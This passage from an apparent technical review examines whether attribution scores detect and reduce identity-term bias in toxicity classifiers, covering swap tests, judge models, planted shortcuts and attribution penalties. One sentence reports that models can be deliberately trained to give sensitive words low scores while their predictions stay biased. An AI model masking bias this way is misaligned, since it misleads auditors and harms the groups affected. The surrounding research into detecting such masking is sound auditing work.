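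Occlusion and individual unfairness both take the classifier's output for the original comment and subtract its output for a version with the identity term changed. Occlusion replaces the term with a blank, and individual unfairness replaces it with another group's name. The two measures are therefore likely to correlate somewhat whatever the classifier has learned.

If the outputs for the original, blanked and swapped comments were unrelated random numbers with the same spread, the difference between original and blanked would still have a correlation of 0.5 with the difference between original and swapped, because both include the original output. If the numbers were also normally distributed, the correlation between the absolute differences would be about 0.22. Real outputs for three versions of one comment are closely related, so 0.22 isn't a baseline to subtract from the figures in the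 table. Still, a correlation like Qwen3-4B's 0.26 may partly reflect the shared original output.

Confidence can also produce agreement. Take two comments with hate scores of 0 and 6, and suppose that in both of them hiding the identity term lowers the hate score by 2 and swapping it lowers the score by 1:

| Original hate score | Drop in probability when hidden | Drop in probability when swapped |
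|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 points | 23 points |
| 6 | 1.6 points | 0.4 points |

The identity term changes the hate score by the same amount in both comments, but both drops in probability are large in the first comment and tiny in the second. Across many comments, this difference alone would produce a correlation between the two drops. Gradients of the probability also shrink when a model is confident.

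This may explain a puzzling result on Qwen3-4B. Wang and colleagues split the model's 4,000 predictions on race in half by gradient length. Average unfairness was 5.02 percentage points in the half with longer gradients and 0.09 in the other, so the first half contained about 98% of the unfairness. Yet the correlation between gradient length and unfairness was only 0.32. Gradient length was apparently very good at finding comments where a swap changes almost nothing, but much worse at ranking the rest. Perhaps the model was certain about the comments where a swap had little effect.

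A researcher could check this by using the model's confidence alone to predict unfairness, or by scoring an ordinary word in each comment instead of the identity term. If "people" or "yesterday" predicted unfairness nearly as well as "black", the scores would be weak evidence of how the classifier treats race. Wang and colleagues report neither comparison.

The attention result is some evidence against a purely mechanical explanation. Attention weights aren't differences between outputs, and they don't automatically shrink as the probability approaches 0 or 1, yet they reached 0.62 on BERT. So BERT probably does give more weight to the identity term in the comments where the choice of group matters. Attention reached only 0.14 on Qwen3-4B, so the results for that model are more open to doubt.

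### What attribution adds if swaps are possible

Anyone who can run the swaps can measure individual unfairness directly, so there is no reason to estimate it from attribution scores. The scores don't save computation either. For two groups, swapping the term and hiding it each take one extra run of the classifier. Scoring every word takes longer. On Qwen3-4B, occlusion took 4.2 seconds per comment and the gradient took 0.24 seconds.

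The main advantage of attribution over swap tests is that it doesn't require paired terms. A swap test for gender needs a list that pairs "aunt" with "uncle" and "actress" with "actor", and some terms, such as reclaimed slurs, have no good equivalent. Occlusion only requires the tester to know which word to hide, so it can also be used on a single long post in which a swap would produce nonsense.

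The list of words to hide may not need to be complete either. Wang and colleagues repeated the gender test with only five pronouns as identity terms ("he", "his", "him", "she" and "her"), but still measured unfairness with their full list of 222 words per gender. The fairness correlations barely changed. But pronouns are unusually common, so five words might not be enough for religion or ethnicity.

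Attribution could also serve as a first filter when people have to write or check each swapped text by hand. If the result for gradient length on Qwen3-4B holds elsewhere, a reviewer could skip half the comments and miss almost none of the unfair predictions. The filter would be about as useful even if the scores work because they reflect confidence.

### Language models and people as judges

A simpler way to look for bias is to ask a language model. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B's predictions on race to two judges, Qwen3-4B itself and the much larger open model GPT-OSS-120B, and asked whether stereotypes or biases had influenced each prediction. In a second version, the judge had to pick the five words that had most influenced the prediction, and the researchers counted the prediction as biased if an identity term was among them.

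| Judge | Predictions counted as biased | Their average unfairness | Average unfairness of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, direct question | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct question | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Gradient length, top half | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

Qwen3-4B's answers to the direct question were misleading, because the predictions it called biased were much less sensitive to swaps than the others. GPT-OSS-120B did better, but the predictions it did not call biased still had an average unfairness of 2.35 points, so it missed most of the unfairness.

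The comparison isn't quite even. Gradient length is computed from the internals of the model that made the prediction, while GPT-OSS-120B was given only the text and the answer. The judges' task was also to classify predictions as "biased" or not, which is different from estimating how far a swap would move the probability. Both judges date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

Attribution scores also helped people somewhat. Six annotators read comments drawn from a set of 48. BERT had classified half of the set and Qwen3-4B the other half, all correctly. The annotators first judged whether a comment was toxic, then saw versions of it highlighted by three attribution methods. They rated from 1 to 5 how much the prediction seemed to rely on racial bias and how easy each explanation was to interpret.

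| Method | Correlation of bias ratings with individual unfairness | Average ease of interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.43 | 2.9 |
| Attention | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| Occlusion | 0.34 | 2.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Gradient × input, length | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| Gradient × input, signed | −0.08 | 2.4 |

Gradient × input with vector length produced the explanations that annotators found easiest to interpret, but these explanations were among the least useful for finding bias. Four of the six annotators said that highlights without a direction helped them more than highlights that separated evidence for a label from evidence against it.

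These figures are very uncertain because they come from 48 comments. If each correlation rests on 48 independent ratings, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.43 runs from about 0.17 to 0.64, so the order of the top few methods could easily be due to chance. Also, no group rated bias from the text alone, and annotators might have guessed some of the unfair predictions just by reading the comments.

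### Faithful scores can be poor detectors of bias

An auditor would find it convenient to choose an attribution method by its faithfulness, meaning how well its scores reflect what the model used. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness by masking the highest-scoring 5% to 50% of the tokens and averaging the drops in probability.

On BERT, DecompX, a method that tracks each token's contribution through the layers, had the largest average drop (16.1) but a fairness correlation of only 0.40. The absolute form of occlusion had one of the smallest drops (0.8) but the highest fairness correlation (0.66). The signed form of gradient × input had a larger drop than its length form (7.4 against 4.9) but a lower fairness correlation (0.30 against 0.49).

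The faithfulness test depends on the ranking of every word in the comment, while the fairness correlation depends only on the identity term. A method can therefore rank "idiot" and "stupid" correctly and still give "black" the wrong score. Absolute values also do badly on the masking test for a reason unrelated to bias. They put evidence for and against the label together at the top of the ranking, so the effects of masking those words partly cancel out.

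Kamp and colleagues found another weakness in such tests. In their experiment with random labels, the plain gradient strongly favored certain positions and tokens, yet its faithfulness results were close to zero, like those of every other method. Removing words can't change a prediction much if the network has learned nothing from them. A faithfulness test would therefore not have shown a user that the gradient's preferences were arbitrary.

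### Why average scores didn't find the fairest model

A developer with several versions of a classifier might want to release the one that relies least on identity terms. Wang and colleagues tested seven versions of BERT, the original and six trained with different methods for reducing bias. For each language model they compared four prompts, including one that asked the model to imagine a world without bias. They averaged the absolute reliance scores on a validation set of 200 to 500 comments and checked whether these averages ranked the versions in the same order as individual unfairness on the test set did.

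For comparison, the versions were ranked by their individual unfairness on the validation set, which is a direct swap test. No attribution method consistently matched this test. On the language models, the swap test ranked the four prompts in the right order, while some attribution methods did well for one kind of bias and badly for another.

Scores can be useful within one model and misleading between models because the relation between reliance and unfairness can differ. Take three comments and two classifiers:

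| | Reliance on the three comments | Unfairness on the three comments | Average reliance | Average unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Classifier 2 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Within each classifier, reliance predicts unfairness perfectly, but a developer who chose the classifier with the lower average reliance would pick the second, which is two and a half times as unfair as the first.

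Methods for reducing bias can easily create such differences. Training on copies of each text with the groups swapped teaches a classifier to give "black" and "white" the same effect, but doesn't teach it to ignore either word. Individual unfairness can then fall substantially while occlusion scores stay high. Wang and colleagues also suspect that these methods change how a model responds to its input, which would make scores from different versions hard to compare.

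The comparison favored the swap test, which was used to predict its own result on new comments. It also covered only four prompts, which have 24 possible orders, so a random ranking would be exactly right about 4% of the time. Still, a developer who wants the lowest individual unfairness has no reason to use the less reliable method.

Group fairness is harder to judge from this experiment. Differences between groups in average reliance didn't predict gaps in error rates, but the gaps measured on the validation set didn't predict those on the test set either. The validation sets were probably too small. With 200 harmless comments per group and a true false positive rate of 10%, the gap between two groups has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The gaps for race in the seven BERT versions ranged from 0.25 to 5.88 points. Many of the differences between versions would therefore be too small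 to distinguish from sampling error.

The failure is therefore not good evidence that attribution scores are unrelated to group unfairness, but it means the positive results concern only individual unfairness. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied individual unfairness more closely because it is conceptually closer to attribution.

### Tests in which the right answer is known

Swap tests show whether the output changes with the group, but not which words an attribution method should have ranked highest. Earlier researchers solved this by planting a shortcut in the training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that researchers then know what the model relies on, which they can't learn from people's opinions about which words are important.

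LIME was the method closest to occlusion in the planted-word test by Bastings and colleagues, and it needed many altered copies of each text to find planted words reliably. For BERT on toxicity comments, it always found a single planted word with 3,000 copies, but found it only 67% of the time with 100.

Identity terms often matter only together with other words. When the label depended on two planted words appearing together in toxicity comments classified by BERT, a reader would have had to go an average of 77 places down LIME's ranking to find both. Gradient length ranked both at or near the top.

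LIME's results also depended on how it removed words. In short film reviews with this two-word rule, 88% of its two highest-ranked words were the planted ones when it replaced words with BERT's unknown-word token, compared with 62% when it used the mask token and 63% when it deleted words. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT handled the unknown-word token better because the token appeared in its training data for the task.

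These shortcuts were much stronger than most real ones because the planted words always determined the label. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a weaker and more natural kind. They inserted one actor's name into a few positive film reviews and another's into a few negative ones, together about 0.3% of the training data, and trained GPT-2, an older language model. When they put the "negative" actor's name into positive reviews, accuracy fell from 84% to 54%. In a separate experiment, a name that appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews, and had the expected label in 80% of those, still lowered accuracy by 4 points.

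Eshuijs and colleagues then scored the name in 1,000 positive reviews, once with the planted actor and once with a random name of the same length and gender. LIME separated the planted names from the random ones better than integrated gradients did. Their own method, which uses the parts of the network that react to the names, separated them even more widely. Their design is a good model for an audit of identity terms, because the random names show how large a score any name gets in that position.

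A test for false alarms needs a model that doesn't use the shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran such a test with images. They trained some networks on pictures in which a small text tag marked one class, and others on pictures without the tag. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it moved more than 85% of other pictures into that class, and as ignoring it if adding it moved fewer than 10%.

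They then ran both kinds of network on pictures with the tag and compared the attribution maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The table shows the similarity, where 1 means identical.

| Method | Hand X-rays: relies on tag | Hand X-rays: ignores tag | Dog breeds: relies on tag | Dog breeds: ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
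| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation (a filtered gradient) | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

With dog breeds, the plain gradient highlighted the tag slightly more in the network that ignored it, so someone who saw only these maps would have suspected the wrong network. On the X-rays, it highlighted the tag more in the network that used it, but a highlighted tag was still weak evidence without a map from a normal network for comparison.

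Adebayo and colleagues did not test occlusion, and their result may not apply to text. A tag has sharp edges that stand out against an X-ray, and some gradient methods may highlight them whatever the network has learned. Hiding the tag would have been a more direct check, since this should barely change the output of a network that ignores the tag. The closest evidence for text is Kamp and colleagues' random-label experiment, which supports the same conclusion.

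The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Only some participants knew which kinds of shortcut to look for. For classifiers that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 out of 5 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants knew about the shortcuts. The maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the faulty classifiers. The median was 2 only among participants who knew about the shortcuts and saw scores for named concepts, such as "tag".

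*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about some explanation methods, including for shortcuts that the user doesn't know about. Whether a shortcut is known matters for text classifiers, because an auditor who already suspects a word like "Muslim" or "gay" can hide it, swap it and compare it with control words. To find an unsuspected word like "niro", which scored high in Kennedy and colleagues' Gab classifier, the auditor has to notice it among thousands of others and recognise it as a fault.

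## Whether a low score means the bias is gone

A developer who finds a high attribution score on "gay" or "Muslim" can train the classifier again with a penalty for high scores on identity terms. Researchers call this attribution regularisation. Ordinary training minimises a task loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier's outputs fit the labels. With the penalty, training minimises:

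loss = task loss + α × Σ over identity terms w in the text of [attribution score of w]²

The developer chooses α, which sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty squares each score, large scores add much more to the loss than small ones. With α at 0.1, a score of 5 adds 2.5 to the loss and a score of 2 adds 0.4.

Training that penalizes high attribution scores on identity terms is expected to lower those scores. Judging whether the classifier has also become fairer requires results that the penalty doesn't target directly, such as error rates and tests that swap one identity term for another.

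### The first version, with integrated gradients

In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, Liu and Avci (2019) penalised integrated gradients scores, a method they note is similar to the earlier one by Ross and colleagues (2017), which used plain gradients. Liu and Avci's classifier was a convolutional network trained on 95,692 Wikipedia comments. Without the penalty, it gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085. With the penalty, the probabilities were 0.141 and 0.144.

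They also compared the penalty to replacing every identity term with the same token. The last two columns show the sum of the gaps between each term's error rate and the overall error rate on template sentences.

| Version | F1, all comments | F1, comments with identity terms | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.8% | 69.2% | 2.77 | 3.51 |
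| Terms replaced with one token | 60.7% | 52.8% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Penalty | 75.2% | 69.7% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The penalty nearly eliminated the gaps in error rates without making the classifier worse at its task. This is good evidence of equal treatment on the templates, because error rates don't depend on any attribution score. But templates such as "Being ___ is wonderful" contain little besides the group's name, so they can't show whether the classifier relies on related words.

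The word vectors suggest how the classifier changed. Before the penalty, the vectors closest to the one for "gay" mostly belonged to swear words. Afterwards, the closest belonged to the padding token, so the network may have come to treat "gay" almost as a blank. Liu and Avci acknowledge as a drawback that the classifier also ignores an identity term when someone uses it as an insult.

The penalty raised training time from 1 minute to 30, because each integrated gradients score needed 50 points along the path. With 10 points, training took 6 minutes.

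### Penalising an average over contexts

Kennedy and colleagues applied the idea to BERT in 2020, using Sampling and Occlusion (SOC) scores. To save time during training, they sampled 5 contexts with a 5-word window, instead of the 20 contexts and 20-word window they used for analysis. One pass through the Gab data took about 20 minutes, compared with about 13 minutes when they penalized plain occlusion scores instead and 5 minutes for ordinary BERT.

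A plain occlusion penalty can be largest in hateful posts, where the definition of hate speech means an identity term should affect the label. In Model A, the toy classifier that responds to context, "Muslims" scores 5 in "I hate Muslims" and 2 in "Muslims live here". The penalty squares these scores, giving 25 and 4, so it is about six times as large in the hateful sentence. SOC reduces this difference by averaging over contexts. If half of the sampled contexts are hostile, the term scores 3.5 in both sentences.

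Kennedy and colleagues argue that a classifier with low SOC scores can still use identity terms in context. Two more toy classifiers illustrate why. As before, H is 1 if the text contains a hostile verb, and M is 1 if it contains an identity term.

Model D: s = −3 + H − 3M + 6HM

Model E: s = −2 + 4H + 3M − 6HM

| Sentence | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims live here | −6, "not hate" | 1, "hate" |
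| I hate Muslims | 1, "hate" | −1, "not hate" |
| I hate Mondays | −2, "not hate" | 2, "hate" |
| SOC score of "Muslims", half of contexts hostile | 0 | 0 |

In Model D, the identity term lowers the hate score by 3 in harmless contexts and raises it by 3 in hostile ones, so the average is zero. Model E does the reverse and gets all three sentences wrong, but its average is also zero, so both models receive the same penalty. Only the task loss favours Model D, and only if the training data contains enough harmless mentions of the group.

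A developer could apply the penalty only to training posts labelled harmless, where a large score is always suspicious. Kennedy and colleagues applied it to all posts.

### Results on Gab and newspaper text

Kennedy and colleagues trained each version ten times and tested it on Gab posts and on their *New York Times* texts. The table gives averages, with standard deviations for the original experiment. The last two columns come from the reproduction by Purohit and colleagues.

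| Training method | F1 on Gab | Newspaper accuracy | F1, reproduction | Newspaper accuracy, reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 ± 3.1 | 77.8 ± 4.8 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| Identity terms removed | 63.4 ± 3.1 | 89.8 ± 3.8 | 57.8 | 84.4 |
| Plain occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 ± 3.2 | 89.4 ± 4.3 | 56.5 | 90.2 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 ± 1.3 | 83.2 ± 5.0 | 64.2 | 74.6 |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 ± 2.5 | 90.1 ± 2.6 | not reported | not reported |

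The stronger SOC penalty cut false positives on newspaper text from 22.2% to 9.9%, about as much as removing the terms did. F1 was 3.2 points higher with the penalty than with removal. With ten runs of each version, the standard error of that difference is about 1.3 points, so the penalty probably works better than removal.

The claim that the penalty also improves hate speech detection is weaker. With α at 0.1, F1 was 1.6 points higher than for ordinary BERT, but the standard error was about 1.1 points. At this setting, the model still wrongly flagged 16.8% of the newspaper texts. A developer therefore has to choose between the best F1 and the fewest errors on newspaper texts.

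The penalized classifiers also made more errors on some other texts. Ordinary BERT flagged roughly 9% of non-hateful Gab posts, compared with about 12% for BERT with the stronger SOC penalty and 14% for BERT with the plain occlusion penalty. When Kennedy and colleagues tested the Gab classifiers on Stormfront sentences, the stronger SOC penalty lowered F1 from 42.8% to 39.2%, about as much as removing the terms did.

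Changes in word rankings may help explain the extra false positives. After training with the penalty, "poisoned" and "blamed" were among the 20 words with the highest average SOC scores. Kennedy and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier had learned from the words around identity terms. But "alive", which ranked 7th, and "stayed", which had risen 5,606 places to 19th, don't have much to do with hate speech.

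"Muslim" fell from 20th to 1,875th. Because the penalty directly lowers the score used for this ranking, the fall shows only that the lower score carried over to posts outside the training data. It isn't independent evidence that the bias had shrunk. The newspaper results are much better evidence, since a classifier could have low scores and still flag those texts.

Purohit and colleagues found the same trade-off on Gab. The SOC penalty gave the best F1, and the plain occlusion penalty gave the fewest errors on newspaper text. They say they lacked the time to run the SOC version repeatedly, so its figures are less certain than the others.

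The results for classifiers trained on Stormfront are more doubtful. In the original experiment, the stronger SOC penalty lowered false positives on newspaper text from 7.7% to 4.6%, although removing the identity terms made almost no difference. In the reproduction, false positives rose from 8.1% to 9.1%. Purohit and colleagues still count the Stormfront improvement among the claims they reproduced.

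### Which gaps between groups shrank

The newspaper test gives one accuracy figure for all the identity terms, so it can't show whether the penalty made errors more equal between groups. Wang and colleagues tested this in 2025 by penalising several kinds of attribution score in BERT and RoBERTa. For each fairness measure, they chose the α that best balanced accuracy and fairness on validation comments.

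The gap in false negative rates shrank most consistently, falling for race, gender and religion. Individual unfairness also fell for race, and the accuracy gap fell for gender. The table gives the results for race, in percentage points, from penalising integrated gradients in BERT. One version of the penalty used the absolute values of the numbers in each word's attribution vector, and the other used the vector's length.

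| Measure | No penalty | Penalty on absolute values | Penalty on vector length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in false negative rates | 8.85 | 2.14 | 3.42 |
| Individual unfairness | 3.64 | 2.98 | 2.90 |
| Gap in accuracy | 1.63 | 3.34 | 3.42 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 1.04 | 3.34 | 3.67 |

The false positive gap more than tripled, even though Wang and colleagues had chosen α to keep that gap small. Harmless comments about Black people differ from those about white people in more than the words "black" and "white", so making those two words less influential doesn't necessarily equalise the error rates. Some of the increase could be due to chance. If two-thirds of the 4,000 test comments are harmless and the classifier flags a tenth of those, the gap has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

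Combining a penalty with changes to the training data reduced individual unfairness much further. For race, the average was 1.47 points with a gradient × input penalty alone and 0.01 when equal numbers of comments about each group were also added. Such a classifier gives almost the same probability whichever group a comment names, but so would one that ignores the words completely. Wang and colleagues report only individual unfairness for these combinations, so it is unknown whether the error rates also became more equal.

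### Which scores still found biased predictions

Low scores could also mislead a reviewer who uses them to look for remaining bias. Wang and colleagues therefore checked again whether attribution scores matched the effect of swapping the identity term, this time in the BERT models they had trained to reduce individual unfairness for race.

Occlusion and the length of the gradient vector worked about as well after training with a penalty as before, and some correlations rose. Attention scores became much less useful, especially when the penalty had targeted attention. Integrated gradients also did worse after training with a gradient-based penalty. A reviewer who knows which score the developer penalised should therefore use a different score to check the classifier.

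This result concerns the order of the predictions, and a correlation does not measure the size of the scores. If training divides every score by ten and leaves individual unfairness unchanged, the correlation stays the same, but a reviewer who investigates only scores above a fixed threshold may now find nothing.

Dimanov and colleagues (2020) warned that suppressed scores could make a biased model look fair. Wang and colleagues suggest that the experiment's results may differ from this earlier work because Dimanov and colleagues looked only at the size of the scores. Other researchers have found that people can deliberately train models to give sensitive words low scores while the models' predictions stay biased.

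### Penalties without a list of identity terms

All these penalties require someone to list the identity terms, but the list may not need to be complete. When Wang and colleagues penalised only five gendered pronouns, gender bias fell almost as much as with their full list. As with detecting bias, though, so few words might not be enough for religion or ethnicity.

Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, developed a method that needs no list. It encourages the network to spread its attention weights, which control how much information each token takes from the others, more evenly. If a_ij is the weight that token i gives to token j, then:

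attention entropy of token i = −Σ over j of a_ij × log a_ij

loss = task loss − α × Σ over layers of the average attention entropy

Entropy is high when the weights are even. With four tokens, equal weights of 0.25 give an entropy of 1.39, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. The loss subtracts the entropy, so it is higher when the network concentrates on a single word, whatever that word is.

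However, a network can spread its attention evenly and still respond differently to "black" and "white". When Wang and colleagues tried this method on BERT and RoBERTa, it reduced individual unfairness in 6 of 12 comparisons on the Jigsaw dataset but only 2 of 12 on Civil Comments.

Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, instead use words that people marked as reasons for a post's label. They add an output to RoBERTa that learns to predict the marked words, and a second component that makes the targeted group harder to identify from the network's internal vectors. If annotators marked "Muslims" as a reason why a post is hateful, this training encourages the classifier to treat the word as evidence in that post, whereas Kennedy and colleagues' penalty pushes the word's score towards zero.

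Talukdar and colleagues then measured how closely integrated gradients scores matched the marked words, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap between the best and worst of eight groups was 0.06 for ordinary RoBERTa and 0.03 for the new version. Unlike the fall of "muslim" in Kennedy and colleagues' ranking, this improvement wasn't built into the training, because the loss didn't include integrated gradients. Most of the improvement came from hiding the group, which alone lowered the gap from 0.058 to 0.036, while learning the marked words lowered it only to 0.052.

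The study compares the quality of explanations between groups but doesn't report gaps in error rates. A classifier could have equally convincing explanations for every group and still flag harmless posts about one group more often. The benefit for ordinary classification is also unclear, because the study gives two accuracy figures for ordinary RoBERTa, 69.2% in the main comparison and 74.8% in the test of separate components. The new version's accuracy was 76.3%.

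### Reliance that moves to other words

A penalty on listed terms can leave the classifier relying on proxies, which are other features that tend to appear with the same group. Suppose training removes the effect of "Muslims" from a classifier, but the word "mosque" takes its place:

s = −3 + H + 5Q, where Q is 1 if the text contains "mosque"

The classifier gives "Muslims visited the mosque" a hate score of 2, so it wrongly flags the sentence. The score stays the same when "Muslims" is hidden or replaced with "Christians", so the classifier passes both the occlusion test and the swap test. Counting false positives on ordinary, harmless posts about Muslims would still reveal the problem.

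Kennedy and colleagues' results contain a milder sign of this. "Mosques" wasn't on their list of penalised words, and it fell only from 4th to 264th of more than 5,600 words, which left it in the top 5% and far above "muslim". Still, its rank did fall, and newspaper false positives fell by more than half, so related words can't have fully replaced the penalised ones. The newspaper test covers only texts that contain a listed term, so it doesn't show how the classifier handles a passage that mentions mosques but contains no listed term.

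Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) found evidence that reducing one bias can increase another, in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*. They trained RoBERTa alongside a simple classifier that used only swear words, so that RoBERTa would learn to use other evidence, and then discarded the simple classifier. This method did not penalise attribution scores. False positives on tweets with swear words fell, but the false positive rate on tweets with ordinary identity terms such as "gay" and "Muslim" rose from 10.2% to 14.0%, and overall accuracy fell from 94% to 90%. RoBERTa may have relied more on identity terms once it relied less on swear words, although the general drop in accuracy could also explain the increase.

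Dialect is a harder case because there may be no identity term to score. Toxicity classifiers tend to give higher toxicity scores to tweets in African American English, including harmless greetings. Zhou and colleagues tried the same kind of training with a simple classifier that used only the estimated dialect of each tweet. The resulting model was still more likely to label tweets as toxic when their authors were Black than when they were white. An auditor who checked only words like "black" would miss this difference.

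Changing the labels worked better. Zhou and colleagues took tweets in African American English that had been labelled toxic and used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite them in the dialect associated with white Americans. If a classifier labelled the rewritten version harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless too. A model trained on the new labels showed less bias by dialect and by the author's race. They present this as a proof of concept. It depends on the rewriting preserving the meaning, since a rewrite that removed an insult would also lead to a harmless label.
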